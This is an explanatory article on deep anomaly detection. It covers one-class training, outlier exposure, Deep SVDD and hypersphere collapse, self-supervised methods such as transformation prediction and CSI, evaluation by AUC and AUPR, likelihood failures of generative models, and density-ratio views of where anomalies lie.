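# Outlier exposure and one-class training in deep anomaly detection

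## What is anomaly detection, and why is it usually trained without anomalies?

Anomaly detection means finding observations that differ considerably from what is considered normal. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network operators to catch break-ins, hospitals to find disease in medical scans, and factories to find faulty parts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions to nineteenth-century work on "discordant observations". Deep neural networks came into use much later. They learn features from raw data such as photographs, whereas older methods relied on measurements an engineer had chosen.

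Anomaly detection differs from most machine learning in its training data. A system that tells cats from dogs learns from examples of both, but most anomaly detectors learn only from normal data, meaning samples of the objects or behaviour they should accept. This is called one-class training. Some methods also give the detector other data to contrast with the normal samples. Outlier exposure adds samples from elsewhere, such as random images from the web. Other methods make synthetic anomalies by altering normal samples. CutPaste, for example, cuts a patch out of a photograph and pastes it back in another spot. With any of these methods, the anomalies that matter most may be of a kind nobody has seen yet.

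### Scores and thresholds

A factory might use a camera above a conveyor belt to photograph every screw it makes. For each photograph x, an anomaly detector computes one number, the anomaly score s(x), which should be low for a good screw and high for anything else. An engineer picks a threshold τ. If s(x) ≥ τ, the belt diverts the screw; otherwise the screw goes into the box.

Probability theory gives the score a meaning. Suppose that photographs of good screws follow a distribution with density h1, so that h1(x) is large for common-looking screws and tiny for photographs that good screws almost never produce. Ruff and colleagues define the anomalies as the set of points where this density falls to some cut-off c or below:

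A = {x : h1(x) ≤ c}

A natural score is s(x) = −log h1(x), which grows as the density shrinks. Any strictly increasing function of that score ranks the screws in the same order, so a detector doesn't need to output real probabilities. We can't write down h1 for photographs of screws, so the detector has to estimate it from examples, or estimate only the boundary of the high-density region, which takes fewer samples.

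The threshold is a separate problem, and a harder one than it looks. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021), in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, recommend setting it from defect-free images held back from training, even when a few defective ones are at hand, because those few may not resemble the defects still to come. The simplest rule takes the highest score among the held-back good images. One odd but acceptable screw can then push the threshold so high that real defects pass. A gentler rule takes a quantile, for instance the score that 99% of the good data stay below, and accepts the false alarms that follow. Another takes the mean of the scores plus some multiple of their standard deviation. (Bergmann and colleagues apply these rules to the scores of single pixels, but the reasoning is the same for whole images.)

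The number of tolerable false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Ruff and colleagues give two cases from finance. A bank whose analysts can investigate only k payments a day wants as many frauds as possible among the k highest-scoring payments. A card company that blocks cards automatically angers a customer with each false alarm, so it has to limit false alarms and catch as much fraud as it can within that limit.

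### Why the training data hold no defects

Bergmann and colleagues point out that manufacturers tune their processes to minimize defects, which leaves a vast supply of defect-free images and very few images of defects. Even for their own dataset, they had to produce the defects by hand. In medicine, the scarce examples are of rare diseases, and in heavy industry, getting another example may mean wrecking a machine.

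The other reason is that anything not normal counts as an anomaly, so no collection of examples can cover every kind. Suppose the factory gathers a thousand scratched screws and a thousand bent ones and trains a classifier to separate them from good screws. The classifier learns a boundary that works for scratches and bends, but a screw with a half-cut thread could fall on either side, because the training data did not constrain the boundary there. The factory could fix the shortage of anomalies by keeping every reject for ten years, but those rejects would still not cover every possible defect.

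If a sample of anomalies represented all future ones, the task would become ordinary two-class classification, which Ruff and colleagues would not call anomaly detection in the strict sense. They also note that known anomalies can improve a detector significantly. Anomalies can therefore be used in training, as long as they are not assumed to represent every kind of anomaly.

Training on normal data alone has drawbacks. Good items can differ from one another as much as they differ from bad ones. Ruff and colleagues report that this problem is common in biomedical data, where healthy people vary a great deal. The normal data can also drift. For example, a new lamp over the conveyor belt changes every photograph, even though the screws are the same. Finally, the training set may contain defects. If a worn machine was already cutting bad threads when someone took the training photographs, the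 detector learns to accept bad threads.

### Defects, semantic anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

An anomaly on the belt can be a defect, which is a local flaw in an otherwise normal object, such as a scratch on a screw's head. It can also be a semantic anomaly, which is an object of a different class, such as a washer where a screw should be.

To a person, the washer is a more obvious error than the scratched screw, but a computer compares pixels unless it is trained to compare something better. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, cats are the normal class, and a white cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats. Detecting the dog therefore requires features that capture what makes an animal a cat. A scratch leaves the rest of the screw perfect, so a method needs features that preserve fine detail to detect it. Defects make up only 2.7% of all pixels in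 the test images of Bergmann and colleagues' dataset. A method that does well on one problem may do badly on the other. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) designed the technique in *CutPaste* after finding that methods built for semantic anomalies did not transfer to defects.

Out-of-distribution detection is a related problem in which the normal training data also has class labels. Suppose the camera also sorts screws into five sizes, and each training photograph is labelled with a size. A classifier trained on those labels gives each new photograph a probability for every size, and if the highest is low, the object probably belongs to none of the five. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that such specialised methods cannot be used without labels, whereas an anomaly detector can always be used on the labelled problem by discarding the labels, though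 it usually does worse.

Papers use the names for this task inconsistently, so the training data are a better guide to a method than its label. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve "novelty detection" for clean training data and "anomaly detection" for data that may contain some undetected anomalies, but note that authors use the two interchangeably. Bergmann and colleagues instead use "novelty" for gross differences and "anomaly" for subtle ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, use "out-of-distribution detection" even when the normal data consist of a single class.

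### Measuring a detector: AUC and AUPR

Because the right threshold varies between applications, researchers mostly compare detectors without choosing one. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal samples wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal sample.

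Suppose a detector gives three good screws anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two defective screws scores of 0.5 and 0.9. There are six pairs of one defective and one good screw. The defective screw at 0.9 scores higher than all three good ones, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two of them, so five pairs are ordered correctly. The AUC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, which here is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

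Good screws are common in a factory. With a hundred of them at each of the three scores and the same two defective ones, the AUC does not change, because 500 of the 600 pairs are in the right order. But to catch both defects, the threshold must be 0.5, and the belt then diverts 102 screws to the inspector, 100 of them good.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects the change. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of anomalies caught. One common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each anomaly. With five screws, the precision is 1 at the first defect and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 83%, which is by coincidence the same as the AUC. With 302 screws, it is 1 and then 2/102, and the average drops to 51%. This sensitivity also makes AUPR figures hard to compare between test sets with different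 shares of anomalies, because random scores give an AUPR equal to that share, which is 40% in the small example and under 1% in the large one.

Ruff and colleagues warn that AUC can look too optimistic when anomalies are rare, and they advise reporting both measures where the application does not favour one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the wider belief that AUPR is simply the better measure for imbalanced data. They write both in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly drawn anomaly, and FPR(t) the share of normal samples that score above t. Then

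AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − P(normal) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

where E is the average over anomalies. The term that separates them is the division by P(score > t), the share of all samples that score above t. Near the top of the ranking that share is small, so a false alarm there weighs heavily in AUPR, while AUC counts every false alarm the same. It follows that AUPR suits an inspector who looks only at the few highest scores. Where a missed defect is far worse than a false alarm, the mistakes to worry about are the anomalies with low scores, and AUPR gives these the least weight, however rare the anomalies are. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Ruff and colleagues also tie the choice to whether precision or the false-alarm rate matters more.

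### The benchmarks

Testing a detector requires anomalies, which are scarce for the reasons above. The easiest solution is to reuse a dataset that is already sorted into classes. In a one-vs-rest benchmark, one class is treated as normal and all the others as anomalies at test time. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, gives ten such tests. For each test, researchers train a new detector on a single class and measure its AUC, then they average the ten results. Hendrycks and colleagues built a harder version, now known as ImageNet-30, from 30 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It requires 30 detectors, each trained on one class and tested against the other 29.

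When these tests use outlier exposure, the auxiliary outliers must not include the test anomalies. For CIFAR-10, the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large dataset scraped from the web, with images belonging to CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 dataset removed. For ImageNet-30, they come from the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, excluding the 1,000 classes in the standard version.

One-vs-rest tests are convenient but somewhat artificial. All their anomalies are semantic, and Ruff and colleagues caution that such uniform anomalies may not represent real ones well. The tests also reverse the usual proportions, with anomalies making up nine out of ten test images in the CIFAR-10 version. Random scores would already give an AUPR of 90% there, so AUC is the more sensible metric to report.

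The leave-one-class-out benchmark reverses this arrangement by treating nine CIFAR-10 classes together as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. When cats are the anomaly, for example, the detector must accept airplanes, birds and trucks but still reject cats. This is harder because the normal data form many separate clusters. Liznerski and colleagues consider this test more challenging, though perhaps less typical.

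MVTec AD, a dataset by Bergmann and colleagues, is used to test defect detection. Ten of its 15 categories are objects, such as bottles, cables, hazelnuts and screws, and five are textures, such as carpet and leather. The 3,629 training images show no defects. The 1,725 test images show 467 good items and 1,258 defective ones, with 73 types of defect. Screws are one of the larger categories, with 320 training images, 41 good test images and 119 defective ones, all in greyscale and with the screw at a random angle. Toothbrushes have only 60 training images. Each category is a separate one-class problem with its own detector, and the main reported score is the average over all 15.

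Papers on MVTec AD report two kinds of AUC, which are not interchangeable. As *Multi-AD* (2026) defines them, image-level AUC measures how well a detector tells whether an image contains a defect, and pixel-level AUC measures how well it locates the defect. The dataset is still heavily used, and *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark for industrial inspection.

### Three training regimes and an ambiguous word

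Liznerski and colleagues sort detectors into three regimes. In the unsupervised regime, the factory trains only on photographs of screws that it assumes are all or mostly good. Unsupervised outlier exposure keeps a one-class objective, such as pulling the normal data together around a centre, and adds a term that pushes auxiliary outliers away. Supervised outlier exposure drops the one-class objective and trains an ordinary classifier to tell screws from outliers, so the region it accepts need not be closed on all sides.

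Comparing the last two tests the argument that anomalies are too varied for any sample to represent. If that is right, an ordinary classifier should do poorly on kinds of anomaly missing from its training outliers, and the one-class objective should do better.

The term "one-class training" avoids the ambiguity of "semi-supervised", which papers use in conflicting senses. Li and colleagues use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data only. They object to "unsupervised" because somebody must first have checked that the data are normal, which they consider a form of supervision. Ruff and colleagues call this usage confusing and keep the word for training sets that mix unlabelled data with some labelled examples, including anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues use "unsupervised outlier exposure" for a setting that, they note, other authors call "semi-supervised".

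Researchers categorize CutPaste differently. Li and colleagues present it as a method that uses only normal training data, which is true of the original photographs. Liznerski and colleagues list it under outlier exposure because the network also trains on altered photographs that serve as anomalies.

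## How does a detector learn from normal data alone?

If one-class training only penalised a detector for rejecting good screws, the detector could avoid every penalty by accepting every image. One-class methods therefore need another requirement. Older methods look for the smallest region that holds most of the normal data. Newer ones train a neural network to do a task well on normal images, in the hope that it will do the same task badly on others.

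### Drawing a boundary around the data

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) goes back to a 1999 technical report by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, which became a journal article in 2001. They wanted to find a simple region that would exclude a new normal sample with a probability of at most ν, a number chosen beforehand. The method uses a kernel, a function that measures how alike two samples are and thereby places every sample in a high-dimensional feature space. It then finds the plane that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin and counts anything on the origin's side as an anomaly. With ν = 0.05, at most 5% of the factory's training photographs fall on that side.

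Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, uses a sphere instead of a plane. It finds the centre and radius of the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data in feature space, and ν again sets how many training samples may fall outside. The two methods are equivalent with the widely used Gaussian kernel. That kernel places every sample at the same distance from the origin, so all the data lie on the surface of one sphere, and a plane and a smaller sphere cut the same cap from it. With this kernel, both methods estimate the high-density region of the normal data, also called a density level set.

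### Deep SVDD

Kernel methods become slow on large datasets because their computing time grows at least with the square of the number of samples. Most early deep detectors used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it, and treated a poor reconstruction as the sign of an anomaly. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) objected that autoencoders are trained to compress images, not to detect anomalies, and that the right degree of compression is hard to choose. Their alternative, Deep SVDD, keeps the sphere but replaces the kernel with a neural network that learns its own features.

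Let φ(x; W) be the list of numbers that a network with weights W outputs for image x, and let c be a fixed point in the same space. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x; W) − c‖² + weight decay

where the sum runs over the n training images and weight decay is a standard penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre under the trained weights W*:

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖²

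For CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on the 5,000 training images of the normal class and copied the weights of its compressing half into φ. They ran training images through this network once, set c to the mean of the outputs, and then trained the network to bring all the outputs closer to c. A second version also fits a radius and penalises only the images outside it, so a few bad training images can stay outside. This version did slightly worse, perhaps because these training sets contained no anomalies.

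The objective does not push anomalies away from c. Ruff and colleagues reason that a network can map thousands of varied images close to one point only by extracting what they have in common, so an image without those common features should land further from c. This is plausible, but the training loss does not measure whether it happens.

### Hypersphere collapse

A network that maps every image to c reduces the distance term to zero, its minimum, but cannot detect defects because every screw, scratched or not, gets a score of 0. This failure is called hypersphere collapse.

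A network with one weight and one bias, φ(x) = wx + b, can reach zero loss by giving every input the same output. Suppose the normal inputs are 1 and 2, and c = 1. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 gives an output of 1 for every input, so the loss is zero, but an anomalous input of 5 also scores 0. Without the bias, and ignoring weight decay, the loss is lowest at w = 0.6. The normal inputs then score 0.16 and 0.04, and the anomaly scores 4.

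To prevent collapse, Ruff and colleagues impose three constraints:

- The centre c stays fixed during training and must differ from the output of a network whose weights are all zero. If training could move c, it could set every weight to zero and put c wherever the output landed.
- No layer has a bias term, for the reason in the example above.
- The network uses no activation function with a non-zero bound, such as a sigmoid, which levels off at 1. Large weights can push a sigmoid to its limit for every image, and the next layer can use that constant output as a bias.

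These constraints exclude many standard network designs. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two ways to allow biases and bounded activations. One injects noise into training, and the other adds a penalty whenever the outputs for a batch of images vary too little. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues still call protection against collapse a "recurring question" in the field.

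On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD reached a mean AUC of 64.8% across the ten one-vs-rest tests. The per-class results that Ruff and colleagues published for the kernel method also average 64.8%, although they had tuned that method on a small part of the test data. Learned features helped more on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where Deep SVDD averaged 94.8% and the kernel method 91.3%. On CIFAR-10, the kernel method did better on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues noticed that most truck photographs divide horizontally into street and sky, and that photographs of deer and of frogs have similar overall colours. A network that builds its features from small patches may be a poor choice for such classes.

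### Predicting transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, dropped the sphere and gave the network a classification problem. Their method is self-supervised, which means that a program generates the training labels from the data itself. When horses are the normal class, it works as follows:

1. Apply 72 transformations to each of the 5,000 horse images. Each transformation combines a mirror flip or none, one of nine shifts (including no shift) and one of four rotations.
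2. Train a classifier on the resulting 360,000 images to predict which transformation produced each one.
3. Apply all 72 transformations to a new image, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer each time.
4. Average the 72 probabilities. A low average marks an anomaly.

The final version of the score also accounts for transformations that are hard to tell apart even on horses. For each of the 72 transformations, Golan and El-Yaniv fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, to the classifier's outputs on the training images. They then scored a new image by how likely its outputs were under these distributions. The plain average performed only slightly worse.

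Predicting transformations is only a pretext task, and the predictions themselves have no use. The classifier's certainty works as a normality score because it learned the task from horses. To recognise how a horse image was rotated, it needs features for legs, heads and backs and their usual arrangement. A frog does not trigger those features in that arrangement, so the classifier spreads its probability over several answers. The method requires a task that the classifier can learn on normal images and that is harder on anomalies.

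Golan and El-Yaniv tested both requirements on pairs of handwritten digits. With 3 as the normal digit, 8 as the anomaly and a classifier trained to tell images from their mirror images, the AUC was 95.7%. Mirroring visibly changes a 3 but leaves an 8 looking like an 8. When they swapped the digits, the AUC fell to 64.6%, because a classifier trained on 8s could learn little from mirroring. Replacing the flip with a seven-pixel shift raised it to 91.9%. Rotation prediction would probably have the same problem with screws photographed at random angles, since a rotated screw looks like any other screw in the training set.

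In another test, they trained a classifier on images of the digit 3, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a 0 to raise its normality score. The 0 gradually came to resemble a 3, while an image of a 3 hardly changed under the same procedure. The classifier had therefore learned what a 3 looks like, even though it was trained only to identify which transformation had been applied to an image.

On CIFAR-10 the method's mean AUC was 86.0%, ranging from 72.4% for cats to 95.7% for automobiles. On larger photographs of cats and dogs it averaged 88.8%, while no competing method averaged more than 52.5%. It did badly when the normal class was very mixed, reaching only 58.0% when the normal data was a CIFAR-100 group of assorted invertebrates.

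Hendrycks and colleagues extended the approach in 2019. Their detector reached 83.3% on CIFAR-10 when it predicted only rotations, and 90.1% when it also predicted translations.

### Contrasting images with shifted copies

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, started from contrastive learning, another self-supervised technique. A program makes two randomly altered versions of each training image by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. The network learns to give the two versions similar outputs and to give different images different outputs. For an altered image with output z, whose partner has output z⁺, the loss is

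−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the partner and every other image in the batch. The loss falls when z moves towards its partner or away from the rest.

Earlier work had found that rotation was a harmful alteration here, because the network then learns to ignore orientation. CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", instead adds copies of each image turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats them as different images, so training pushes them away from the original. A small additional classifier predicts which rotation the program applied, much as in Golan and El-Yaniv's method.

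To score a new image, Tack and colleagues find the training image whose output vector is most similar to the new image's, then multiply that similarity by the length of the new image's vector. Training tends to make these vectors longer for normal images, so a high product suggests a normal image. For the full score, they repeat this for each rotation and add the rotation classifier's output.

How the network treated rotated copies of an image made a large difference. Ordinary contrastive learning reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10. Training the network to treat rotated copies as the same image lowered this to 76.5%, while the full method, which treats them as different images, reached 94.3%.

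Tack and colleagues regard each shifted copy as out-of-distribution relative to the original. CSI therefore uses altered normal samples as stand-in anomalies and needs no outside data, but whoever chooses the alteration has to guess what an anomaly looks like. On textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made the detector worse than plain contrastive learning, while random noise made it better. Adding outside images as further negatives also made the results worse. Tack and colleagues blame the contrastive loss, which makes the network separate the outside images from one another too, and this does not help detection.

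The mean AUCs on the CIFAR-10 one-vs-rest benchmark rose quickly over these years:

| Method | What the network learns to do | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (2018) | Map normal images close to a fixed point | 64.8% |
| Transformation prediction (2018) | Name which of 72 transformations was applied | 86.0% |
| Extended transformation prediction (2019) | Predict rotations and translations | 90.1% |
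| CSI (2020) | Match versions of an image and separate rotated copies | 94.3% |

Some of the rise comes from changes in the network rather than better training tasks. Deep SVDD used a small network with three convolutional layers, while the later methods used larger residual networks. When Tack and colleagues reran rotation prediction with the same network as CSI, its AUC rose from 83.3% to 88.4%. The extended version barely changed, at 89.8%, so CSI still led by more than four points when the methods shared a network. These results are historical, and many later detectors start from pretrained features instead of training a network from scratch.

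### Why density models can fail on house numbers

The most direct way to find anomalies is to estimate the density h1 of normal data with a neural network and flag images of low density. Generative models, which learn to produce new images like their training data, can provide this estimate. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

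Researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed in the street. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns images into random noise with a reversible function, which lets it compute the density of any image exactly. Researchers report the result in bits per dimension, the negative logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers were about 3,300 bits more likely under the model than new CIFAR-10 images.

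PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, two other generative models, failed in the same way. Neither averaging five Glow models nor stopping training early helped. In the results that Tack and colleagues compiled, Glow's likelihood gives an AUC of 8.3%, far below chance, for detecting images of house numbers when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the likelihood does slightly better than chance on CIFAR-100 images, with an AUC of 58.2%.

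Nalisnick and colleagues trace the failure to simple pixel statistics. House-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. A density that peaks in the middle assigns high values to data packed closely around the middle. They showed with an approximate calculation that a simplified version of Glow should assign higher likelihood to the house numbers, whatever its weights. By the same reasoning, fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it did. Images of a single uniform colour scored as more likely than any real photograph they tested.

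High dimensions make this worse. In a bell-shaped distribution over thousands of independent pixel values, density is highest at the peak, but nearly all samples lie far from it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes this as a problem of typicality, where an anomaly can be closer to the peak than normal data are. Even a perfect density estimate would then rank the anomaly as more normal, so the problem may be using density as the score.

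Later researchers disagreed about how much of the failure was due to the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in all photographs, rather than what the pictures show. Detection improved when they changed the flow's layers to favour meaning over local detail. Others corrected the likelihood for how simple the image is. In Tack and colleagues' compilation, one such correction raises Glow's AUC to 95.0% on house numbers, but only to 73.6% on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely. CSI scored 99.8% and 89.2% on the same two tests.

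Newer generative models have the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also assigns a higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that generative models are not a principled solution, and uses a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the normal data gives a calculated AUC of about 86%. A wrong model centred far to the left gives about 92%, because its anomaly score rises steadily towards the right, where the anomalies are. The exact density is the worse detector here because it contains no information about where anomalies lie.

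In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures of likelihood-based detection to modeling raw pixels rather than to likelihood itself. They estimated the density of pretrained features instead, and their detector performed on par with the best methods of the time. This is good evidence that likelihood can work, but the detector depends heavily on the pretrained network.

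Two papers from 2026 keep the flow but change its input or how its output is used. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) distorts each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of normal data. Normal data then received higher likelihoods than outliers, as they should. This happened even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored data. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses the noise into which the flow turns an image instead of the likelihood. Images from outside the normal data produce noise that looks unlike a random draw, and a statistical test can detect this with a controlled rate of false alarms.

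The failure may occur mainly with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the failure is rare in data arranged in tables, such as payment records.

### One-class objectives in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and modify Deep SVDD, and they are still working on its old weaknesses. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists collapse first, then the use of rules of thumb to set the centre and radius, which may not give the best sphere, and the fact that users cannot see why the network rejects a sample. A follow-up, *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), applies when the normal data have class labels, such as screws sorted by size. It trains a separate sphere for each class and learns the size of each one.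 Samples from the other normal classes help to place each sphere's boundary, and the detector accepts any sample that falls inside at least one sphere.

Recent work often applies the method to data other than ordinary photographs. *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) uses the Deep SVDD objective to detect break-ins in computer networks, representing the traffic as a graph that changes over time. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) treats radar echoes without a target as normal data and sets the threshold on a second batch of training data to obtain a chosen false-alarm rate. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) adapts the objective to quantum computing, and its account of Deep SVDD repeats the advice to fix the centre away from zero. Radar and network traffic have no obvious equivalent of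 a neural network pretrained on millions of photographs, which may be one reason a method that learns its features from normal data alone remains attractive there.

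## What does a detector assume about where anomalies lie?

A detector trained only on photographs of good screws must also score photographs it has not seen, and the training data don't determine what those scores should be. The classic one-class methods put the boundary where normal data become sparse, which is the best rule if anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. If anomalies cluster in one place, a different rule catches more of them.

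### The ratio of two densities

Suppose that anomalies, like normal data, follow a distribution. In the notation of Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, normal data have density h1 and anomalies have density h2. The best detector accepts a photograph x when

h1(x) / h2(x) ≥ ρ

and flags it otherwise, where ρ is a threshold that sets the number of false alarms. "Best" has an exact meaning here. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more anomalies. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUC.

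In the earlier example with two bell curves, normal data on the left and anomalies on the right, the ratio is e^(2−2x). It falls steadily as x grows, so the best detector flags everything to the right of some point. The wrong model did better than the exact density because it happened to rank nearly all points in the same order as the ratio.

In practice nobody knows h2. If we set h2(x) = 1 everywhere, which makes anomalies uniform over the input space, the rule becomes

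{x : h1(x) ≥ ρ}

One-class methods estimate a density level set of the normal data and flag inputs that fall outside it. Flagging these inputs is equivalent to thresholding the ratio of the normal density to the anomaly density h2, with h2 uniform. Training on normal data alone therefore still assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed.

### Anomalies as "not concentrated"

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the common description of anomalies as not concentrated. They measure concentration against a reference distribution, and call a sample anomalous when the density of normal data relative to that distribution is at most a threshold ρ. If the normal data and the reference distribution have ordinary densities h1 and h2, the relative density is h1/h2, and the definition matches the ratio test.

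The user defines an anomaly by choosing a reference distribution and a threshold. Steinwart and colleagues criticize many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, for implicitly assuming a uniform reference distribution, which lets the user choose only the threshold.

How much the choice of reference distribution matters depends on the detector's purpose. If an engineer is content to call a screw anomalous whenever it is rare relative to that distribution, the choice can't be wrong, because it defines what an anomaly is. But break-ins on a computer network exist whether or not they are rare by any measure. The reference distribution is then a guess about where break-ins lie, and a bad guess limits the detector however much normal data it has. The detector can find the level set almost perfectly and still be poor at catching intruders. Steinwart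 and colleagues call this model error.

They also object to testing anomaly detectors on labelled classification problems, because the result doesn't separate the quality of the guess about where anomalies lie from the quality of the learning. The same objection applies to the one-vs-rest benchmark. A high AUC on CIFAR-10 may mean that a method estimates its target region well, or that its implicit h2 happens to suit photographs of other objects.

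### Why classifying against noise works in the limit

An old trick turns one-class training into ordinary classification by labeling randomly generated points as anomalies and training a classifier to separate them from the normal samples. Steinwart and colleagues explained when this trick is sound.

Take n normal samples and n points of uniform noise, and look at a small region of volume v around some input x. On average, it contains n·h1(x)·v normal samples and n·v noise points. The normal share is therefore

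h1(x) / (h1(x) + 1)

which exceeds one half exactly where h1(x) > 1. Giving each noise point a weight of ρ changes the 1 in the denominator to ρ and moves the boundary to h1(x) = ρ. A classifier that predicts the more common label in every region has found the level set, without estimating a density anywhere.

Steinwart and colleagues proved that a series of classifiers approaches the lowest possible classification error if and only if its accepted region approaches the level set, so the two goals are equivalent. They also proved that a support vector machine is consistent if its kernel is flexible enough and its penalty on complexity shrinks slowly enough as n grows. This means that, as n grows, the probability of its error being within any chosen distance of the minimum approaches 1. The result holds for noise drawn from the chosen reference distribution, and they warn that other ways of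 generating artificial samples may lead to bad results.

The same argument yields a way to compare detectors without any real anomalies. The weighted classification error is

(alarm rate + ρ × volume) / (1 + ρ)

where the alarm rate is the share of new normal samples that the detector flags, and the volume is the share of noise points that it accepts. Of two detectors with the same alarm rate, the better one accepts less noise.

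Steinwart and colleagues used this measure on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, which they summarised as 12 measurements for each of 11,664 one-hour windows. A mixture of Gaussians and the classifier trained against uniform noise both did much better than the one-class SVM at nearly all thresholds. They concede that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM, which does not use a reference distribution. The measure also uses no labelled break-ins, so it shows how well each method finds the level set but not how many intruders the method would catch.

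### Why uniform noise fails for images

A square with sides of 0.5 covers 25% of a square with sides of 1. With 12 measurements, as in the network data, a cube with sides of 0.5 fills 0.5¹², or about 0.02%, of a cube with sides of 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the fraction falls to 0.5³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Even if normal images used half the range of every pixel, no noise image anyone ever generates would land among them.

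The consistency theorem still holds, but it describes a limit that no training set can approach. A network trained to separate cats from uniform noise only has to check whether neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as they do in photographs but not in noise. A photograph of a dog passes the same check, so the network accepts it. The noise constrained the boundary only in regions that contain no photographs.

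The difficulty arises with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. In the network experiment, the smallest accepted regions plotted occupy about a millionth of the input space. With 10,000 noise points used for training, a region that small would contain an average of 0.01 points.

The assumption that anomalies are uniform over the space of images is unrealistic, and neither more noise nor a better algorithm would fix that. If it were true, practically every anomaly would look like the static on an untuned television. The exact level set would be the best detector of static, but it would be of little use to a factory that needs to find scratched screws in photographs.

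### "Rare" depends on how you measure

A uniform distribution is also less neutral than it looks. Suppose a machine cuts square metal plates whose width x, on a scale from 0 to 1, has probability density 2x, so narrow plates are rare. A detector that flags widths with a density below 0.2 will flag plates narrower than 0.1, which make up 1% of production.

Suppose a colleague records the area, u = x², instead of the width. The area is at most t exactly when the width is at most √t, which has probability t, so the area is uniform on [0, 1]. Every area has density 1, and no plate is rarer than any other. If someone records x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1/(2√v), where v is the new value, and the smallest plates now have the highest density. The plates have not changed, and each of the three numbers can be computed from either of the others.

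This happens because density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. A change of coordinates that stretches a region lowers the density there, and one that squeezes it raises the density. For an invertible function f, the density at the new point is

h1(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures the local stretching.

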